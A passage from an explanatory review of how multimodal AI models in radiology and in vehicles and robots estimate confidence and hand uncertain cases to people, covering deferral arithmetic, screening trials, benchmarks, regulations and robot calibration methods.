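Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Multimodal Foundation Models using Public Internet Data*, consider a user with no labelled cases. Their method searches the web for images of each possible diagnosis, estimates how likely each image is to show that diagnosis, and calibrates on the results. They tested it on models that match images to labels, not on generative ones, and report that it reached the target coverage on several medical datasets in early experiments. But they acknowledge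 that web images and a hospital's own films are not exchangeable, so the method has no formal guarantee. A hospital would need labelled films to check the coverage, and it could use those for calibration instead of the web images.

### Recalibrating with local cases

The most direct remedy is to label cases from the new setting. The hospital can use them to refit a correction such as Platt scaling, which Byun and colleagues recommend as standard practice for medical models, or to retrain the score itself, as Khanmohammadi and colleagues did.

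The calibration method that works best in one hospital may not work best in another. *MVC-Bench* ranked seven calibration methods for each of eight models, first on familiar data and then on data from elsewhere. It compared the two rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when they are identical, near 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are reversed. For images of diabetic eye disease, the correlation was negative or close to zero for most models. A hospital should therefore compare methods on its own cases before choosing one.

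Recalibration also takes time, because a new sample contains few cases of a rare condition such as pneumothorax. The hospital could label extra films that show one, but it would then have to correct for the changed case mix. If the scanner or the patients change again, the new calibration may be wrong too.

### Changes that none of them covers in advance

None of these methods can account for a change in the relation between the image and the correct answer. Suppose a hospital uses a model to answer whether a patient needs urgent treatment, and then adopts a guideline under which small pneumothoraces no longer need it. The films look the same as before, so the model gives the same answers with the same confidence scores. The weights for new inputs would all be 1, because the inputs have not changed. The proportion of "Yes" answers would also stay the same, so the software would wrongly estimate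 that as many patients need urgent treatment as before.

Adaptive conformal inference and local recalibration can adjust to the new guideline only after someone has judged cases under it. Until then, the hospital has to learn of the change from another source and suspend automatic acceptance itself.

A similar problem arises when the correct answer is not among the options. If a chest X-ray shows a new implant and the only options are pneumothorax, fluid, pneumonia and no abnormality, even a prediction set containing all four omits the correct answer. Sudden changes are also difficult when the model stays confident, because all the methods need some data from the new setting before they can adjust. The first car to encounter an unfamiliar road layout has no such data, and a robot can create unfamiliar situations through its own movements.

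## Fallback policies in medicine

When a hospital cannot accept a model's answer about a chest X-ray, it can send the X-ray to a radiologist, add a second reader, order another image, or take a fuller patient history. It can also use the model only to decide which X-rays radiologists read first, or let the model report alone on X-rays it confidently calls normal. The confidence score must meet different requirements under each policy.

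| Policy | What the score has to do | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Defer to a clinician | Pick out the cases where a clinician would do better than the model | The system accepts wrong answers, or clinicians reread cases the model had right |
| Ask a second reader | Pick out the cases the first reader got wrong | The second reader mostly repeats correct work |
| Get another image or more history | Distinguish missing evidence from a gap in the model's training | Patients have tests that a radiologist's reading would have made unnecessary |
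| Reorder the worklist | Rank films by the chance of urgent disease | An urgent film waits behind routine ones |
| Report alone on confident normals | Keep errors among accepted "No" answers below a strict limit | Nobody looks at a film that shows disease |

A score that predicts the model's own errors may be of little use for choosing which films need a second reader. Suppose a radiologist misreads 50 of 1,000 films and the hospital has capacity for 100 second readings. If those 100 films include 30 of the misread ones and the second reader corrects 60% of them, the errors fall from 50 to 32. If the score is unrelated to the radiologist's mistakes, the 100 films include about 5 misread ones and the errors fall only to 47. Disagreement between the model's answer and the radiologist's report is a more direct reason for a second reading, although this check fails when both miss the same finding.

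Another image helps only if the current one lacks the evidence, and a low confidence score alone cannot establish this. The hospital therefore needs a separate image-quality check, or a radiologist, to choose the right response. Asking for more history has some experimental support. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) varied what radiologists saw alongside chest X-rays and found that clinical history improved their diagnoses.

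A worklist should be sorted by the probability of disease rather than by the model's confidence in its answer. A "Yes" at 0.97 and a "No" at 0.97 are equally confident, but the "Yes" belongs at the top of the list and the "No" at the bottom, with the uncertain films between them. Only the order matters, so the score need not be calibrated. Mistakes matter less under this policy than under the others because a radiologist still reads every film, but a bad ranking can do harm. With 30 films waiting and four minutes per film, a pneumothorax ranked last would wait almost two hours, about an hour longer than the average film does now. The hospital can limit this delay by setting a maximum waiting time for every film.

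Suvrankar Datta, a radiologist who leads an AI evaluation group in India, accepted in an interview with the medical broadcaster ReachMD that a model could prioritise scans mostly by itself, alerting a person when its confidence is low. But he considered even 99.9% accuracy too low for a model to diagnose patients without human involvement.

The confidence score must be most reliable when AI reports normal films alone, because no later reader can catch its mistakes. In an informal poll that the Radiological Society of North America ran around a 2025 conference debate, 68.4% of respondents agreed that current AI was not good enough for fully autonomous chest X-ray reading (RSNA, *AI and Chest X-Rays*). General-purpose multimodal models were far from reliable enough in the tests described earlier. None could certify any medical answers at a 5% error limit, and no confidence threshold met that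 limit on the brain scans of glioma patients.

### The error of model and clinician together

A hospital that defers some cases has to count the clinicians' errors as well as the model's. If $a$ is the acceptance rate, $r$ the model's error rate on accepted cases and $h_d$ the clinicians' error rate on deferred ones, the combined error rate is

$$E_{\text{team}}=a\,r+(1-a)\,h_d.$$

Suppose the model decides 60% of cases and gets 2% of them wrong, and clinicians decide the other 40% and get 15% of them wrong. The combined error rate is $0.6\times0.02+0.4\times0.15=0.072$, or 7.2%. Clinicians make 60 of the 72 errors in every 1,000 cases.

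To judge whether the model helps, the hospital also needs to know how often clinicians would have been wrong on the cases the model kept. Call this rate $h_a$. Without the model, the error rate would be

$$E_{\text{clinicians}}=a\,h_a+(1-a)\,h_d.$$

If clinicians get only 1% of the kept cases wrong, this comes to 6.6%, so adding the model makes the hospital less accurate. Subtracting one formula from the other explains why:

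$$E_{\text{team}}-E_{\text{clinicians}}=a\,(r-h_a).$$

Clinicians read the deferred cases with or without the model, so their error rate on those cases doesn't affect the comparison. The model reduces errors only if it makes fewer than clinicians would on the cases it keeps, which tend to be easy for clinicians too. A hospital that compared the model's 2% error rate on the cases it keeps with the clinicians' 6.6% across all cases would wrongly conclude that the model was the safer reader.

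The hospital could still decide that saving 600 readings is worth six more errors per 1,000 cases, especially if films are going unread. The cancellation also assumes that clinicians read the deferred cases as well as they did before. The combined error rate would match that of clinicians alone if their error rate on those cases fell from 15% to 13.5%. If the time they save lets them reach 13%, the combined rate falls to 6.4%, slightly better than clinicians alone. If harder work and fatigue raise their error rate on those cases to 17%, the combined rate is 8.0%.

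A hospital may not be able to get $h_a$ from ordinary records, because a radiologist's report is often the only diagnosis on file. It can measure $h_a$ by running the model without showing clinicians the output, letting them read every film as usual, and having experts establish the correct diagnosis for a sample of the films the model would have kept. The hospital should do the calculation separately for missed disease and false alarms.

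### Evidence from image classifiers

Researchers first tested these policies with image classifiers, which give scores for fixed diagnoses and produce no text. *Combining the Strengths of Radiologists and AI for Breast Cancer Screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) simulated deferral on mammograms from German screening. The software decided the cases it was confident about, both normal and suspicious, and referred the rest to a radiologist. On its own, it was less accurate than the average radiologist. On mammograms from sites outside its training data, software and radiologists together had 2.6 percentage points higher sensitivity and 1.0 point higher specificity than radiologists alone, with the software deciding 63% of the cases. Several of the researchers worked for Vara, the company that makes the software.

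CoDoC, introduced in *Enhancing the Reliability and Accuracy of AI-Enabled Diagnosis via Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens et al., 2023), chooses between the classifier and the clinician by comparing their past results. It needs the classifier's score, the clinician's decision and the true diagnosis for each past case, but not the images. From these it estimates which of the two is more accurate at each score. For example, if the classifier were right on 80% of cases with scores between 0.2 and 0.6 and clinicians were right on 88%, CoDoC would defer those cases to a clinician. If the classifier were right on 99.5% of cases with scores below 0.2 and clinicians on 99%, it would accept the classifier's result.

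On British mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual two readers with an arbitrator, missed cancers at the same rate, and would have cut clinicians' workload by 66%. On chest X-rays for tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5 to 15% for three of the five commercial classifiers.

For each deferred mammogram, both studies used the decision a radiologist had already made during ordinary work. This assumes that $h_d$ stays the same when radiologists read only the hard cases, which the studies could not test.

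In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023) tested the policy of reporting alone by running commercial software on films from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. The software recognised 1,090 of 1,100 abnormal films, a sensitivity of 99.1%, and classed 120 of the 429 normal films as normal. It would therefore have reported 130 films as normal, and 10 of those reports (7.7%) would have been wrong. One of the 10 films showed a critical abnormality. A hospital with a 5% limit on errors among accepted answers would have to reject this system despite its high sensitivity.

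The software compares more favourably with the hospitals' own radiology reports, which identified only 72.3% of the abnormal films, though 93.5% of the critical ones. The software might therefore still pass the test $r<h_a$, but these overall figures do not give the radiologists' error rate on the 130 films it would have kept.

### Trials in live screening

The best randomised evidence on changing the number of readers comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, reported in *Screening Performance and Characteristics of Breast Cancer Detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence Trial* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, software scored each mammogram for cancer risk, and only those with high scores went to two radiologists.

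Screening with the software detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group, and radiologists made 44% fewer readings. The trial's later results, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, showed that 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women appeared between screening rounds with the software and 1.76 without, which met the trial's standard for being no worse. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so the extra detections cannot be credited to the choice of readers alone.

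A system closer to Leibig's has run in German breast screening. In *Nationwide Real-World Implementation of AI for Cancer Detection in Population-Based Mammography Screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 463,094 women. The software labelled mammograms normal when its confidence was high, and issued an alert when a radiologist dismissed one it had rated highly suspicious. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without. But they chose when to use it, so the groups may have differed in ways the statistical adjustment missed.

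In both screening studies, a radiologist still read every mammogram. The studies support using a score to allocate readers or prompt another look, but they did not measure the harm of leaving accepted cases unread. Neither study used a generative multimodal model.

*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) describes a working hospital system where a generative model drafted radiograph reports and radiologists corrected and signed them. Across 23,960 radiographs, half of them read with the model's help, the drafts shortened reporting time by 15.5%, and colleagues who reviewed a sample found no loss of quality. In a separate test on 97,651 radiographs, the model flagged 72.7% of unexpected, clinically significant pneumothoraces and gave false alarms on about 0.1% of the other films. These flags could help radiologists read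 urgent films sooner, but radiologists would still need to read the unflagged films, which would include more than a quarter of these pneumothoraces. The study did not test deferral based on confidence.

### RadLE 2.0

Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE), from Datta's group at Ashoka University, the Centre for Responsible Autonomous Systems in Healthcare (CRASH Lab), tests large multimodal models on difficult diagnoses. The original version could not test deferral, because its prompt told the models to give one diagnosis with no statement of uncertainty. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari et al., 2025) reported results on 50 X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. Four radiologists averaged 83%, four trainees 45% and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari et al., 2025) reported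 that Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 51% on the same cases in a single run through Google's web interface and averaged 57% over three runs through the API.

*Radiology's Last Exam 2.0* (RadLE 2.0) has 200 cases and lets a model answer "I don't know". Ashoka University's staff profile *Suvrankar Datta* lists it as a technical report and leaderboard released in July 2026. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes the results for 16 models and a panel of radiologists. Each answer comes with a confidence from 0 to 4. A correct answer earns points according to its confidence, a wrong answer loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. The radiologists scored 988.7 of a possible 2,000 points, and the best model scored 758.

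| Index | What it combines | Leading model |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence-weighted | Correctness and stated confidence | Claude Fable 5 |
| Accuracy | Correct diagnoses only | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Handover readiness | Reliability of the answers given, the share of cases answered, and handing over of uncertain cases | Muse Spark 1.1 |

A different model led each index, so a hospital that chose by accuracy would not have picked the model that was best at handing over cases. Open-weight and medical models answered nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence. According to the lab, several models would have scored much better if they had declined more cases.

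The exact scoring is unclear. Datta told ReachMD that confidence, from 0 to 4, is multiplied by +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. This would give at most 800 points over 200 cases, so the scale of 2,000 must involve some other weighting. If a full-confidence answer is worth 10 points, a reader who was always fully confident would need to be right on about 75% of cases to match the radiologists' score and about 69% to match the best model's. These percentages are conversions of the scores, not the accuracies that RadLE measured.

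Equal gains and losses also encourage exaggeration. If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct and a stated confidence earns or loses $w$ points, the expected score is

$$p\,w-(1-p)\,w=w\,(2p-1).$$

Whenever $p$ is above 0.5, the best choice is the largest $w$. A model that is 55% sure therefore scores best by claiming full confidence, and it should decline only when its chance of being right is below 50%. If an error is as bad as 20 reviews, the hospital wants the model to decline whenever that chance is below 95%. A model could rank first on the confidence-weighted index and still answer far too often for this hospital.

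The handover index comes closer to measuring deferral, but it combines several properties into one number. A model that answers many cases with some errors could get the same index as one that answers few cases very reliably. A hospital would need separate figures for the acceptance rate, the error rate among accepted answers, and the clinicians' error rate on the cases the model handed over.

Difficult cases also reveal little about the routine films that a hospital would most like to automate. Every case in the original RadLE had a single diagnosis that a reader could make from the image without laboratory results. A reader who lacked the skill was right to decline such a case, but no evidence was missing. If the new cases follow the same rule, RadLE 2.0 cannot show whether a model asks for another scan when one is needed.

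### Is the clinician a safe fallback?

The radiologists earned just under half the available points on RadLE 2.0, so the person who receives a difficult case may also get it wrong. How reliable the fallback is depends on who is on duty. Trainees did far worse than radiologists on the original RadLE, yet at night a trainee may be the only person available to read a deferred film. A hospital should measure $h_d$ for the staff who will read deferred cases, during the shifts when they will read them.

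Clinicians can be overconfident too. *80% ביטחון, רק 37% הצלחה* (גואטה, 2026), a Hebrew news report, describes findings by researchers at the University of Haifa, the Technion and Rambam hospital that correct diagnoses fell to about 37% on hard X-rays while the professionals' confidence stayed very high. One researcher described this as a human limitation in decision-making, not a lack of professionalism. A rule that sends a case to a specialist only if the radiologist feels unsure could therefore miss many errors.

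A model's answer can also mislead the person checking it. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion too much. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* by asking 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI, some of which were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
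|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect, but very experienced radiologists still gave the right grade less than half the time after a wrong suggestion. Part of the difference could come from the cases, since the right and wrong suggestions appeared with different mammograms. The experiment also took place outside normal clinical work, and radiologists may take more care when a mistake can injure a patient.

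Displaying a model's confidence to warn clinicians about doubtful answers may not improve their decisions. When Agarwal and colleagues showed radiologists AI predictions as probabilities, diagnoses did not improve on average. Predictions near 0 or 1 tended to help, while uncertain ones tended to make readings worse. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement and treated the two as independent, although both came from the same film.

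This result seems to conflict with automation bias, because the radiologists relied on the predictions too little instead of too much. But the two experiments used different tasks and displays, and a person can ignore good advice on one film and follow bad advice on another. For deferral, the harm from uncertain predictions matters most, because the system sends those cases to a clinician. It seems prudent to hide the model's answer until the radiologist records a first reading, then show it if the two disagree. The hospital would have to test this too, since the extra step takes time.

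Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to assign a case to either the AI or a person than to have a person use the AI's prediction. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the experiment's researchers, and Eric Topol also argue for clearly separate roles in an editorial announced in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025). Separating the roles avoids automation bias on deferred cases, but it also removes the person who might have caught the model's errors on accepted cases, so the error limit for those answers matters more.

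Deferral also changes the radiologist's work. Suppose 60 of every 100 films are easy and take one minute each, and the other 40 take four minutes each. A radiologist needs 220 minutes to read all 100. If the model reads all the easy films and the hospital still expects the radiologist to read 100 films per shift, the radiologist needs 400 minutes. A manager who counts films would see no change in workload, although the reading time has nearly doubled and the radiologist no longer gets a break from hard films.

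The pressure to save time could also weaken the check. Datta told ReachMD that trainee radiologists in India may have to report 100 to 200 scans a day, and he predicts that those who receive AI drafts will eventually stop correcting them carefully. In Japan, he said, AI looks for missed findings after the radiologist has written a report, and he predicts that radiologists there will become less careful because they know another check will follow.

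Clinicians may also lose skills if a model does much of their work. The Decoder cites a 2025 Polish observational study of colonoscopy in which doctors who regularly used AI saw their detection rate for precancerous growths fall from 28.4% to 22.4% when they worked without it. Other changes over the same period could explain some of the drop, and the software was not a multimodal language model. Still, a hospital that relies on radiologists as its fallback should keep giving them some ordinary films to read without AI.

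### What the FDA requires

Software that analyses medical images for diagnosis is generally a medical device in the United States, and its maker usually needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The federal regulation for radiology triage software, 21 CFR 892.2080, includes a safe fallback in the device's definition. The software may alert clinicians to urgent images, but it may not remove cases from the reading queue, and standard care remains the default for every case. If the software fails or misses a pneumothorax, the image is still in the queue for a radiologist to read. The labelling must also describe when the software may not work as expected, such as when image quality is poor.

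In *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development* (2021), the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts say that when a person is involved, developers should focus on how well the person and the AI perform together, which $E_{\text{team}}$ measures. The document offers guiding principles but does not require a test or set a maximum error rate.

The FDA's 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends that manufacturers report performance with confidence intervals and break it down by patient subgroup. These intervals describe average performance, not the uncertainty in an individual patient's result. The guidance does not set a calibration standard or require every device to decline uncertain cases.

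### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if EU law requires an independent body to assess the device, which covers most diagnostic software. For high-risk systems, it sets several requirements that bear on fallback policies:

- Article 13 requires instructions that state the system's accuracy and any known circumstances that could affect it.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people interpret the output, override it and stop the system in a safe state. It must also help them remain aware of automation bias.
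- Article 15 requires suitable accuracy and robustness. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to achieve robustness, but does not make them compulsory.

These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, including medical devices. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed regulating AI in medical devices mainly through the EU's device rules, which would stop many of the Act's requirements from applying directly to these devices.

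The EU's Medical Device Regulation already requires software to perform reliably for its intended use, and requires makers to reduce the risks from a fault as far as possible. But software can give a confident wrong answer without having a fault in the usual sense. For example, it can miss a pneumothorax while running exactly as designed.

Both the American and European rules depend on the maker's intended use, which leaves a gap for general-purpose chatbots. Datta and colleagues surveyed ten radiologists and trainees and found that many used consumer AI apps to discuss cases and interpret difficult images, though the sample is too small to show how common this is. A doctor who uploads a scan to such an app gets the chatbot's answer with no tested threshold or deferral system.

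Neither set of rules specifies how many wrong answers a hospital may accept, how it should measure calibration, or how many local cases it needs to validate a threshold. They also don't specify who must take a deferred case, how quickly, or how accurate that person must be. This matters, for example, when a hospital stops a model that has been clearing 600 of every 1,000 films, because the radiologists' load rises from 400 films to 1,000. The AI Act requires a way to stop the system safely, but the hospital has to find the radiologists to read the other 600.

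## Fallback policies in vehicles and robots

Unlike a deferred chest X-ray, which can wait for a radiologist, a car in moving traffic can't pause while someone decides what it should do. Each action a model takes also changes the situation in which it chooses the next one. If a delivery robot picked the right direction 99% of the time at each of 100 junctions, and its mistakes were independent, it would complete the route without an error only about 37% of the time. In practice, a wrong turn may also put the robot in a corridor that its instructions don't describe, which makes the next mistake more likely.

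A confidence score also goes out of date. At 50 km/h a car covers about 14 metres a second, so it travels about 10 metres while computing a score that takes 0.7 seconds. It needs to compute a new score quickly at every step.

The risk of stopping also depends on where the vehicle is. Stopping is harmless in an empty car park but dangerous in the fast lane of a motorway. Suppose a car in fog has a 2 in 1,000 chance of crashing if it carries on, 5 in 1,000 if it stops in its lane, and 1 in 1,000 if it drives slowly to a lay-by. A system that treated stopping as the safe default would choose the most dangerous of these options.

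### The minimal risk condition

SAE International's J3016 document defines the levels of driving automation. It uses the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a vehicle cannot or should not continue its trip. The best stopped state depends on the circumstances. A car with a failed sensor may still be able to reach the hard shoulder, while one that has lost its steering may have to stop where it is. At level 3, the system can rely on a person in the car to take over, but at level 4 it must be able to reach the minimal risk condition without one.

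J3016 also distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives the car information or advice, such as confirming that a lane is closed, and the car keeps driving itself. A remote driver steers and brakes, so remote driving depends much more on a fast connection.

| Fallback | When it helps | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | The system needs time or a better view | Faster traffic comes up from behind |
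| Stop | The place is safe to stand in | The car blocks a junction or an ambulance |
| Switch to a simpler controller | A well-tested routine can finish the manoeuvre | It relies on the same faulty camera |
| Ask a person nearby | The instruction is ambiguous | The person is absent, distracted or wrong |
| Remote assistance | The car can wait safely for advice | The connection drops or too many cars ask at once |

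A system can combine fallbacks. For example, it might slow down, ask for advice, and pull over if no answer comes within ten seconds. Before it asks, it must therefore have a safe stop that it can carry out alone.

Robot designers face the same choice on a smaller scale. Cutting power to a robot arm that is holding a pan of hot oil may make it drop the pan. The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 therefore distinguishes between cutting power immediately and cutting it after a controlled stop.

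### What the driving rules require

UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that keep themselves in lane while the driver does something else. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the car must start a minimum risk manoeuvre and normally aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s². From 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, stopping at that rate takes about 9 seconds and 163 metres. The car still has to perceive the road correctly over that distance, even if it made the request because it was perceiving poorly.

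The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 requires fully automated vehicles to reach a minimal risk condition by themselves. California's Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024, requires driverless cars from July 2026 to have a voice link that emergency services can use to reach a remote operator.

The technical standard UL 4600 calls for a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a vehicle is safe, but sets no pass mark. Another standard, ISO 21448, covers harm from a system that works as designed but misjudges the scene, including errors a model makes with high confidence.

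These are the requirements as originally adopted or later extended, and the rules are still changing. The UN forum for vehicle regulations had planned to vote in June 2026 on a broader regulation for automated driving, so a developer needs to check which versions are in force. The texts described here set no maximum calibration error for a model and no minimum number of remote operators for a fleet.

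### Calibrating a robot's confidence

A VLA's confidence score has to predict whether the robot will complete its task, but training teaches the model only to imitate the next movement. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested whether the probabilities of those movements can serve as a substitute. OpenVLA, one of their four models, produces seven tokens per step, one for each dimension of the movement, such as rotating the wrist or closing the gripper. Their basic score is the average probability of the chosen tokens:

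$$c_t=\frac{1}{7}\sum_{d=1}^{7}\max_k p_{t,k}^{(d)},$$

where $p_{t,k}^{(d)}$ is the probability of option $k$ in dimension $d$ at time $t$.

All the tests took place in LIBERO, a simulator in which a robot arm carries out tasks such as moving a bowl onto a plate. Each model made 500 attempts at each collection of tasks. For OpenVLA and MolmoAct, calibration error tended to be lower where the robot succeeded more often. UniVLA and NORA, whose tokens don't correspond to separate dimensions of movement, showed no such clear pattern.

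One proposed correction is a prompt ensemble. A language model rewrites the instruction in 20 ways, such as "grasp the bowl" for "pick up the bowl". The VLA produces a confidence for each version, and the software averages them. The robot acts only on the original instruction. This cut OpenVLA's ECE by up to about 40%. ECE fell in five of six combinations of model and tasks and rose slightly in the sixth, which used MolmoAct.

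The other correction fits Platt scaling to each action dimension separately before averaging. The ECE of one dimension could be twice that of another, perhaps because demonstrations contain many examples of closing the gripper and few of rolling the wrist. Separate corrections gave a lower ECE than a single correction, by almost 20% in some cases.

Unlike ordinary Platt scaling, this method can change how movements are ranked. Suppose one movement has probabilities of 0.99 for the gripper and 0.61 for the wrist, and another has 0.80 for both. Both average 0.80, so a single correction would give them the same score, but separate corrections for the gripper and wrist could give them different scores. The comparison measured only calibration error, so it doesn't show whether the ranking improved.

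OpenVLA's calibration also changed during a task, improving until about halfway through and then levelling off or getting worse. After an irreversible mistake, such as knocking over a bottle, the model can be confident about its next movement even though the task can no longer succeed.

One possible policy is to let an uncertain robot approach an object and decide just before contact whether to continue. Zollo and Zemel illustrate this with two attempts at a task involving a wine bottle. In one, confidence started low but recovered, and the robot succeeded. In the other, confidence fell sharply before contact and the robot knocked the bottle over, so an alarm could have prevented the accident. But they selected these examples, and in a third the rule would have interrupted a successful attempt. The thresholds also depended on the percentage of the task completed, which nobody knows until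 the task ends.

### VLAConf and CalVLA

Many newer VLAs generate a continuous movement rather than tokens, so they have no token probabilities to average. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates confidence from the model's internal state, measuring how closely the current state resembles successful demonstrations at the same point in the task. For example, an open gripper is normal before the robot grasps a cup but a bad sign once the robot should be lifting it.

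One method measures how familiar a robot model's internal state is by assigning a random list of +1s and −1s to every step of every successful demonstration and training a small network to predict the list from the state. The lists are unpredictable, so the best guess for a state that occurs $n$ times is the average of its $n$ lists. As $n$ grows, the +1s and −1s cancel, and the mean squared value of the guess, which serves as the score, falls to about $1/n$. A state that resembles 100 demonstrated steps scores about 0.01, and one that resembles a single step scores about 1. The method takes the average or maximum score over the attempt so far and converts it into a probability of success using Platt scaling, which must be fitted to labelled successes and failures.

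The table shows the results in LIBERO for π0.5, a model that generates continuous movements and succeeded in about 91% of attempts. Here AUROC measures how well the score separates failed attempts from successful ones.

| Confidence score | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same success rate for every attempt | 0.017 | 0.094 | 0.500 |
| Logistic regression on internal states | 0.056 | 0.072 | 0.731 |
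| VLAConf | 0.062 | 0.068 | 0.876 |

The constant score had the best calibration but could not identify any failures. Prompt ensembles have a milder form of this problem. When Huang and colleagues tested them on a version of OpenVLA, the ensemble had a lower ECE during the task than VLAConf (0.028 against 0.119) but a worse Brier score (0.165 against 0.107), because its scores stayed close to the average success rate. The ensemble also took 713 milliseconds per score, compared with 65 for VLAConf.

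They also tested the score as a trigger for switching controllers. In 300 simulated attempts, π0.5 alone succeeded 88.7% of the time. When an expert controller took over briefly in the 10% of attempts with the highest risk scores, success rose to 94.7%, compared with 89.7% for random handovers in 9% of attempts. With VLAConf, success fell to 92.0% when the expert stepped in on 30% of attempts, while handovers at a fixed time in 27.3% of attempts gave 94.0%. Some of these differences may be due to chance. The researchers also chose which attempts to assist after seeing each full recording, whereas a working robot would have to decide during the attempt.

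VLAConf is the only one of these three VLA methods that its developers tested on a physical robot, in 151 attempts by a Franka arm. For comparison, the last column of the table gives the Brier score from always predicting the task's success rate.

| Task | Successes | ECE | VLAConf's Brier score | Constant's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup on a table | 48 of 50 | 0.101 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
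| Toy duck into a cooker | 43 of 53 | 0.053 | 0.155 | 0.153 |
| Folding a towel | 24 of 48 | 0.158 | 0.271 | 0.250 |

The constant prediction did at least as well on every task. It has an unfair advantage because it uses the test's own success rate, but for the towel it just predicts 50% every time. Huang and colleagues conclude that the score remains informative on real robots. These results don't show that the score predicts which attempts will fail.

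*CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) changes the VLA itself. It pairs moments from a successful and a failed attempt at the same task, each about the same fraction of the way through, and trains OpenVLA to assign its movements at least 0.2 more confidence in the successful attempt. On 100 simulated test cases, the AUROC for detecting failures rose from 0.449, slightly worse than chance, to 0.733.

The robot's success rate fell from 58% to an average of 55% over three training runs (58, 54 and 53 successes). The drop is small enough to be chance, but the training may have caused it by making the model less confident in the correct movements that can begin a failed attempt. A linear probe on the unchanged model reached an AUROC of 0.644 without affecting the robot's behaviour, and the difference between the two methods was not statistically conclusive. Godwin tested neither calibration nor an alarm, so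 it is unknown whether the better ranking would prevent enough failures to make up for the lost successes. A developer should probably try the probe first.

### How a prediction set becomes a question

These scores estimate how likely a robot is to fail but don't identify what kind of help it needs. KnowNo, which Ren and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses conformal prediction to decide when the robot should ask for help. A language model lists possible next steps, and calibration on labelled tasks determines which of them enter the prediction set. The robot carries out the step if the set contains only one, and asks a person to choose if it contains several. For example, if someone says "put the cup in a bin" and there are two bins, both options may enter the set, in which case the robot asks which bin to use.

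For tasks with several steps, KnowNo calibrates on the lowest confidence the model gave to a correct step in the plan. Its prediction sets then contain a correct option at every step with the chosen probability. But the method assumes the robot can physically carry out whatever step the planner selects.

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, drop this assumption by basing the options on what the robot would actually do:

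1. The robot's controller proposes ten possible sequences of movements.
2. A world model, a network trained to predict what the camera will see, generates the likely result of each one.
3. A multimodal model describes each result in words, such as "the robot inserts the block into the right hole". The software merges descriptions with the same meaning and adds the option "none of the above".
4. The multimodal model gives each option a probability, and conformal calibration determines which ones enter the set.

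If the set contains one proposed action, the robot executes it. If it contains several options, the robot asks a question. If it contains only "none of the above", a person takes control and demonstrates the movement, which is later used to train the robot. A verbal answer can't help here, because the instruction is already clear but the robot can't carry it out.

The multimodal model tends to overlook options that the controller never proposes. Suppose someone says "put the block in the hole on my dominant-hand side", and all ten proposals use the right-hand hole. If asked directly, the model is likely to pick that hole. Yuan and colleagues therefore first ask the model what the person might mean. If the model assigns a 0.1 probability to the person being left-handed, "none of the above" also gets about 0.1, because no proposal uses the left-hand hole.

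The experiments tested the system in simulation and on a real Franka arm that put a cup in a bin or a block in a hole. Calibration used 80 scenarios with a coverage target of 85%, and the method reached the target while asking fewer unnecessary questions than the alternatives. On ambiguous instructions, asking raised success by about 15 percentage points over a version that never asked, which is only three more successes in 20 trials.

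The system also needed less physical help. On the cup task, a person controlled the robot for 6% of the steps, compared with 10% when people intervened whenever they saw fit and 16% when disagreement among several controllers triggered a request for help. Each spoken question counts as one step of help in these figures. The difference may seem smaller to someone who has to stay near the robot all day to answer questions.

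The guarantee assumes that the descriptions match what the robot's movements would do. If the world model wrongly predicts that a badly gripped cup will land in the bin, conformal calibration cannot correct the description. As with a hospital's automatic answers, 85% coverage doesn't guarantee that at most 15% of the actions the robot takes without asking will be wrong.

### Guarantees over a whole route

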